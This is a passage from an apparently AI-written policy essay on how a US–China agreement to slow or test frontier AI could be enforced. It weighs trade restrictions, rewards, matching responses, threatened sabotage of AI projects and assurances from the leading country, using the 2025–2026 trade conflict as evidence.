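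The threat also has to be believable. If the United States would lose 50 by carrying it out, and the deal is worth only 30 more to it than a race, China could reasonably suspect a bluff.

A threat meant to bring China into a deal is compellence, which is usually harder than deterrence. Once China had joined, the United States could threaten to reimpose the same restrictions to deter it from cheating, provided the United States had lifted them.

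The United States has several things it could throttle, each with drawbacks:

| What the United States could restrict | Why it would hurt China | Why the threat might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of Chinese goods | The United States bought about 11 percent of China's exports in 2025 | That share was about 19 percent in 2018, and China has found other customers |
| AI chips and rented computing power | China cannot yet make enough of its own | The United States already withholds the best chips whatever China does |
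| Jet engines, chip design software and ethane (a raw material for plastics) | China has few other suppliers, and almost all its imported ethane is American | American exporters would lose a major customer |
| Payments in dollars | Chinese banks and exporters rely on them | The disruption would spread to American trade and world finance |

### The trade conflict of 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently tried most of these restrictions on China, except for a broad cut-off from the dollar, over trade, drugs and technology. It never asked for AI safety measures in return, but the conflict still shows how China reacts to US economic threats.

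China's most effective reply was to restrict exports of *rare earths*, a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers use several of them in powerful magnets for car motors, missiles and computer drives. China mines about 70 percent of the world's rare earths and refines about 90 percent.

| Period | What the United States did | What China did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to May 2025 | Raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent | Raised its own to 125 percent and required licences to export seven rare earths | After about a month, they cut the new tariffs to 30 and 10 percent |
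| May to July 2025 | Restricted sales of chip design software, jet engine parts and ethane | Approved rare earth exports slowly | China agreed in June to speed up approvals, and the United States lifted its restrictions by early July |
| September to October 2025 | Extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, then threatened an extra 100 percent tariff | Announced much broader rare earth controls, covering some goods made abroad | On 30 October, they agreed to suspend these measures for a year |

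Both sides gave way within weeks, whereas successful sanctions take four years or more on average. This suggests that a throttle could work in time to affect a slow AI breakout. The pressure was immediate because factories on both sides ran short of things they could not buy elsewhere. Ford, for example, closed a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 for lack of magnets.

But China did not give in to American threats alone. It retaliated each time, and the United States made concessions too, including on technology controls it had previously called matters of national security. This need not count as failure for Goldstein and Salib, who want a mutual deal and not a Chinese surrender, but it does mean that the United States should expect to make concessions to get one. Both governments also conceded only things they could easily take back. Slowing frontier AI would be a much larger concession,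 since neither could recover the lost time.

The conflict also made the United States more cautious about imposing penalties. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. After the October 2025 meeting, the White House said that China would "effectively eliminate" its rare earth controls, but *Under cover of trade truce with Trump, China expands economic pressure toolkit* (Chu, 2026) reports that Beijing instead moved quickly to expand its means of economic pressure during the truce.

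This caution had limits. In November 2026 the United States tightened its controls on Chinese use of AI chips just before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two governments had by then extended their truce to 10 January 2027 and agreed on a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs. They had also set up a Board of Trade. In May, *The Missing Deliverable* (Evenett, 2026) had described the planned board as most plausibly a way to undo the 2025 tariffs gradually. If that is right, the United States is giving up its tariffs in exchange for farm sales and calmer relations, and will have fewer left to offer for an AI agreement.

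The legal basis for American tariff threats has also become less certain. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers act used to impose many of the 2025 tariffs does not authorise tariffs. A president who wanted to restrict Chinese imports with tariffs would have to use other laws, several of which require an investigation first.

### How cutting trade uses up leverage

A threat to stop trade weakens as the remaining trade shrinks. The economist Albert Hirschman explained in 1945 that a country gains power over another when it can interrupt trade the other would find hard to replace. Once the first country carries out its threat, the other starts looking for replacements, which weakens the next threat.

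ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* observed in autumn 2025 that China had become less vulnerable to American tariffs because it depended less on the American market. Its exports to the United States fell by about a fifth that year, but its total exports grew. China had also been buying more soybeans from South America, which allowed it to stop buying American soybeans for months in 2025. This hurt states that had voted for Trump.

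The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger modelled the same process in 2024. In their model, countries that fear coercion make themselves less dependent on the powerful country, even though they lose some of the benefits of trade. Power also rises steeply as one country approaches complete control of a supply. If China makes 95 percent of a product, the other producers together would have to expand twentyfold to replace it, compared with fivefold if it makes 80 percent. A few new mines and refineries could therefore remove much of China's power over rare earths, and in July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in the main American producer. A few successful Chinese chip factories would reduce US power over chips in the same way.

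Some American strategists want to go further and separate the two economies. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, warns that this would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over the next decade, and prefers to separate only selected sectors. Complete separation would also make an AI agreement harder to enforce, because the United States could no longer threaten to penalise China by withholding trade.

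The United States would therefore make the best use of its ability to throttle trade by threatening to do so and never having to carry out the threat. Apart from that threat, both countries would have to leave the trade alone, a restraint that neither has shown since 2018.

### How China sees a slowdown

Chinese leaders have said for years that the United States wants to hold their country back. In March 2023, Xi accused Western countries of "all-round containment". The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published that October, opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that keep other countries from developing AI. Chinese officials can easily present an American call for a slowdown as another attempt to hold China back, since the United States is ahead in AI.

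Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a conversation in Beijing in which a Chinese expert was told that the Americans and Soviets had needed over a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The expert replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". One remark proves little about Chinese policy, but it suggests that an arms control precedent that reassures Americans may alarm the Chinese.

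American supporters of pacing have given China reason to suspect that the export controls would stay in place whatever it promised. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and its allies reason that if AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can risk slowing down only if China is slowed down too. In May 2026, CFR published an argument for combining narrow talks with "maximum pressure", on the grounds that China has little willingness to make or keep robust commitments on AI safety.

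China can distrust American motives and still worry about AI. In 2024 leading Chinese computer scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a statement on "red lines", one of which was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. China objects to terms that preserve the American lead, and Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse them. A penalty that applied equally to both countries would be harder to dismiss as containment than one that only the United States could impose.

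### What the two governments have agreed on AI

The agreements between Washington and Beijing are still mostly about talking:

- *November 2024.* President Biden and Xi agree in Lima that humans, and not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, an accord that China Focus calls modest.
- *May 2026.* Trump and Xi discuss AI in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent names two main risks, the use of AI as a weapon and AI that escapes control.
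- *September 2026.* They set up the dialogue and the channel for reporting AI incidents at a summit in Washington.
- *November 2026.* They meet again in Shenzhen. Bessent says they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the September agreement, which use different names for the talks. The White House called them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese version refers to AI. Both governments described the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and scheduled the next exchange for November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third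 Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

Before the Washington summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted in *AI Safety* that there would be little agreement on AI. Afterwards, analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The Center for American Progress had urged the two governments in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to put pacing on the agenda of their dialogue. But Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that both Trump and Xi rebuffed calls from American AI companies to slow down.

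None of this gives either country anything to enforce. A government can hardly violate a promise to exchange views, and the guardrails have no published content. The incident channel could become more useful if the two countries agreed on what they must report and how soon, because both could then recognise a missed report as a breach.

China may also have the political advantage in any bargain over penalties. Analysts told Reuters that Trump had gained little from his three summits with Xi in 2026, while Xi had strengthened his position (AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026)). The two expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

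### Could other countries act together?

If the United States and China will not restrain each other, other countries might try to restrain both. Several control supplies that frontier developers need, including lithography machines from the Netherlands, processors from Taiwan and memory chips from South Korea. The European Union is a large customer of both countries. It bought about 15 percent of China's exports in 2025, more than the United States did, and about 18 percent of American goods exports in 2024.

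Some people want such countries to combine this power. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers should act together against economic coercion by the great powers. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes that middle powers first form an agreement on AI, then put pressure on countries outside it through trade restrictions until even the superpowers have reason to join. Scher and colleagues instead propose a treaty led by the United States and China, but they expect that states with specific leverage over AI development might later join its council.

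The suppliers could in theory do great damage. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all stopped deliveries, American and Chinese developers would soon have almost no new advanced chips, apart from those China makes itself and the few made in the United States. American developers would probably suffer more, because they buy far more of these chips.

Each supplier depends on the countries it would have to punish. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, so it is the government least likely to cut off the United States. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops, and its memory makers run large factories in China. The Dutch company ASML made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China, and its best machines use light sources built in California. The United States could respond to a Dutch embargo by withholding those light sources.

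A dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia shows how quickly China can retaliate against a smaller country. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned company because it feared that the owner was moving technology and production out of Europe. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which finish about 70 percent of its chips. The chips are simple and cheap, but carmakers in several countries soon warned that they would have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

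The European Union is big enough to threaten the United States, but it has done so with mixed success. In July 2025 it accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports and put off its planned retaliation. In January 2026 Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. EU governments discussed retaliating against €93 billion of American goods, and he withdrew the threat within four days. Falling financial markets and talks with NATO probably influenced him too, but the episode suggests that European countries can resist the United States when they all regard something as vital. They have not agreed that AI testing is vital, and the EU has postponed some of its AI rules for the sake of competitiveness.

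The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets it restrict trade, investment and access to public contracts when another country uses economic threats to change European policy. The law would not apply to a country that dropped its own AI safety rules, because that would not be coercion. The EU could use it if the United States or China threatened the bloc for enforcing European AI rules, which is the more likely dispute.

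A coalition would also have to decide whether to punish both powers. If it acted only against China, it would confirm the Chinese view that safety rules are a form of containment. If it also acted against the United States, several members would risk losing American military protection. The governments most able to take that risk, such as Switzerland's or Brazil's, supply little that frontier developers need.

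These countries could do more with product rules like the EU's, which they would be willing to keep for their own safety. They could all bar hospitals, banks and public bodies from using any new frontier model, American or Chinese, without an independent test report. Such a rule would be retorsion at most if it respected their trade commitments. It would cost American developers more, since they have more paying customers in these countries. Like the EU's rules, it would reduce the gain from exempting developers from safety standards at home, but it would not stop a race for a decisive lead.

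## Would rewards, matching responses or threats of force work better?

Sanctions against the United States or China would be hard to organise, and either country could easily retaliate. Some scholars of international agreements also doubt that punishment is the main reason states keep their promises.

### Why states keep agreements

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. Officials negotiate terms that their country can accept, and afterwards it is easier to follow the rule than to reconsider it before every decision. The paper attributes most lapses to unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time that large changes take. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, for example, only about half its members had fully reported their use of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries that could not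 collect the data without expert help, which sanctions would not have provided.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance is generally high but thought this proved little, because states tend to sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. For example, the SALT II arms agreement allowed American and Soviet nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent.

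Demanding treaties need stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that charge each other 100 percent tariffs. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating. But even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

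Some countries also cheated deliberately. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, one of the warship agreements between the world wars, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 percent larger than announced, a difference that unclear wording cannot explain. The United States apparently missed most of Japan's violations and did little about those it suspected, so spying was a less reliable check on warships than Coe and Vaynman's account implies.

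The history of oil tanker rules partly supports both sides. From 1954 to 1978, international limits on how much oil tankers could discharge at sea had little effect. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all owners complied. The new rule was much easier to check, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. But Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000.

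Chayes and Chayes's account fits the easier AI safety standards. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late, and a small country may have nobody who can test a frontier model. In such cases, help and clearer rules would do more good than penalties. But the argument of Downs and colleagues applies to demanding rules, such as one that makes a leading developer wait while a rival catches up. The United States and China have the expertise to comply, and the more they value the lead, the more reason they have to cheat. Even Chayes and Chayes expect security treaties to require stricter compliance than others.

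A demanding AI agreement would therefore need some way to make cheating unattractive, but this need not be a sanction.

| Tool | Speed | Cost to the country using it | Credibility | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Months or years | Lost trade | Weak against large economies | Moderate, mostly trade retaliation |
| Rewards that the giver can withdraw | Hours or weeks | The benefits themselves, for as long as the other side complies | Strong if the giver loses little by stopping | Low |
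| Matching | Weeks or months | The dangers of a renewed race | Strong for countries with frontier developers | High |
| Threatened sabotage | Possibly days | Retaliation, perhaps war | Disputed | Very high |

### Rewards for compliance

A country that makes a threat has to carry it out only if the threat fails, but a country that offers a reward has to keep providing it for as long as it works. Countries that kept their safety standards could receive safety research, access to advanced models, or computing power.

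A reward deters cheating only if the giver can take it back. Governments cannot take back safety research or model weights once they have shared them, but they can cut off online access to a model, or access to rented computing power, within hours. Safety research may still be worth sharing because careful developers abroad make everyone safer.

In an earlier example, sanctions that began after six months took until month 18 to cancel a government's profit from an exemption. If its partners could impose the same monthly loss after one month by withdrawing benefits, they would cancel the profit by month 3.

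A shared laboratory would offer a larger reward. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals under which only an international institution could develop models trained with more than a set amount of computation, 10²³ operations in one proposal and 10²⁴ in another. Members that cheated could lose access to the institution's models. But the United States and China would first have to give up building such models themselves, which is a much greater concession than keeping a testing rule.

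Countries that already lead in AI have less to gain from rewards. China would value computing power more than safety advice, but computing power would also help it catch up with the United States, which in Gan's model shortens how long a pause can last. A government might even threaten to drop its safety rules so that others would reward it for keeping them. Offering a reward also achieves nothing if the recipient expects to get it either way, as Pakistan did with American aid in the 1980s.

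Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that benefit sharing and credible promises of non-aggression might help rivals move from threatening each other to a verified agreement. They present this as a research question, and nobody has yet worked out what share of the benefits would satisfy both the United States and China.

### Matching a rival's moves

Under a matching policy, a country pauses development as long as its rival does and resumes if the rival resumes. The main US–Soviet arms treaties relied on a similar threat. *Against racing to AGI* compares how supporters of racing see the choice of whether to race with how it looks after accounting for the dangers of a race and doubts about winning.

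| What the two countries do | Payoffs as supporters of racing see them | Revised payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but they can illustrate how matching would work if the countries faced this choice repeatedly. On the first view, a country that breaks away gains 1 in each round until its rival responds, then loses 1 in each later round. On the revised view, it gains nothing until its rival responds, then loses 2 in each later round. On both views, the rival does better by racing than by waiting, so its threat to match is credible.

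Carrying out the threat also lowers the rival's own payoff from 3 to 2 or 1. Countries outside the race face the same danger of catastrophe but have no say in the decision. If the accusation of cheating was false, the response starts a race that neither side wanted.

If Country A exempted its developer from testing, a rival that responded by dropping its own tests would only add a second untested model to the danger. The rival could instead keep its tests and match Country A's speed by lifting its own limits on the pace of development, although the race itself would still be dangerous.

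A response that only matches the violation may also be too weak. Downs and colleagues stress that a punishment has to hurt the violator at least as much as the violation could benefit it, whether or not the punishment looks proportionate. Suppose a country trains a model in secret for three months. If its rival then resumes development for only three months, the cheater may keep its lead. The rival would have to continue until it had caught up, and by then both countries might find it hard to stop. Most countries could not make this threat because they have no frontier developers.

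### Threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterring a bid for superintelligence by threatening to disable the project. They called this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the reasoning:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone.
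2. Rivals would therefore prefer to disrupt the project before it succeeded. They could do so, because frontier AI depends on large data centres that are hard to protect.
3. A state that expects this has little reason to make the attempt.

Sabotage would take away the gain from cheating, whereas sanctions add a penalty. In theory this makes sabotage attractive, because no realistic sanction can outweigh the prospect of a decisive lead. But Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, objected that a state whose project is sabotaged ends up roughly where it would have been if it had stopped voluntarily. If sabotage had a 60 percent chance of working, the state would keep a 40 percent chance of success and lose little by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which would slow the work and reveal the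 state's intentions.

Critics also doubt that governments would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a country could approach superintelligence in many small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at AI that does AI research entirely on its own. But AI already speeds up the development of its successors, so a country might cross that line gradually too. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes.

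Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the same American policy might instead deter countries from sabotaging an American AI project, because they would have to consider the risk of nuclear war.

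Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without using nuclear weapons. He expects constant suspicion and a serious danger that one side would misread the other. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of force. They also see a practical contradiction, because AI projects would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments watch and disrupt the work.

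Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates the danger of war. Their proposal includes agreed escalation steps, regular talks and inspections to make conflict less likely. They think states will accept inspections only under pressure. They may be right, but talks and inspections do not require a threat of attack, and the threat gives each side a reason to hide its projects from inspectors.

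### Assurances from the leader

A country may cut corners on safety because it fears what a rival would do with a lead. The leading country could reduce this fear by promising not to use its advantage to threaten other states' survival. This would lower what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, and in their model teams take more care when enmity is lower.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. They mainly aim to prevent a war over AI, but they note that frightened governments might also develop AI more recklessly to keep up. They describe two kinds of measure. *Costly signals* give the government something to lose if it breaks the promise, such as its reputation. *Foreclosure guarantees* would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to use AI in the way it promised not to.

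Promises are hard to believe when power is about to shift. A government that could soon dominate everyone else may care much less about its reputation, so an aggressive one could promise restraint and then break its word once it had the lead. Even a sincere government may change its mind or lose an election. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that states cannot trust such assurances, and give the example that American promises would not reassure Russia.

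Patell and Guest accept that reassurance would probably fail if a rival was certain that the United States would gain a decisive lead and that it wanted to use that lead against them. But rivals are unlikely to be certain. Suppose China sees a 50 percent chance that such a lead is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's independence. The combined risk is 12.5 percent. An assurance that halved the last of these chances would reduce the combined risk to about 6 percent, which might be enough to make China more patient.

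Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own infrastructure more resilient to attack. Current American policy makes reassurance harder because it states an aim of dominance in AI, which a rival could reasonably take as a warning.

### A graduated response

An agreement could combine most of these tools, starting with the cheapest and easiest to reverse. The leader's assurances would apply throughout, and at each step members would state what the country under pressure had to do to end it.

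1. *Consultation.* Members ask for an explanation within days and offer technical help. This suits lapses caused by unclear rules or a lack of staff. It fails if the government uses the talks to gain time.
2. *Suspended benefits.* Members cut off shared models and rented computing power, and stop accepting the country's safety tests. This fails if the country does not need the benefits or its companies can get them through someone else.
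3. *Sanctions.* Members exclude the developer's new models from their markets, then extend the penalty to the state and restrict chip sales. This fails if members disagree, fear retaliation or act too slowly.
4. *Resumed development.* Members with frontier developers lift their own limits on speed but keep their tests. This fails if the cheater already has a decisive lead, and it ends the restraint that the agreement was meant to protect.

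Threatening sabotage is a poor last step in this sequence, because countries that fear an attack would be less willing to admit inspectors at the first step.

A gradual response can also encourage gradual cheating. The treaty required the Soviet Union to place its radars on the edge of its territory, but it placed some up to 400 kilometres inside the border. The United States did not react, and Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to build the Krasnoyarsk radar about 700 kilometres inside. Members of an AI agreement would therefore need to question even small breaches and treat repeated ones more severely.

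Members could take the steps in order if a country gradually stopped enforcing its testing rules, but a secret breakout would leave too little time for that. In Gan's example, even a one-month delay in responding ended cooperation about four months sooner. The agreement would therefore have to let members skip steps in an emergency. A cheater would then have a strong reason to disguise a breakout as an ordinary lapse, so that its rivals would spend the first weeks asking for an explanation.
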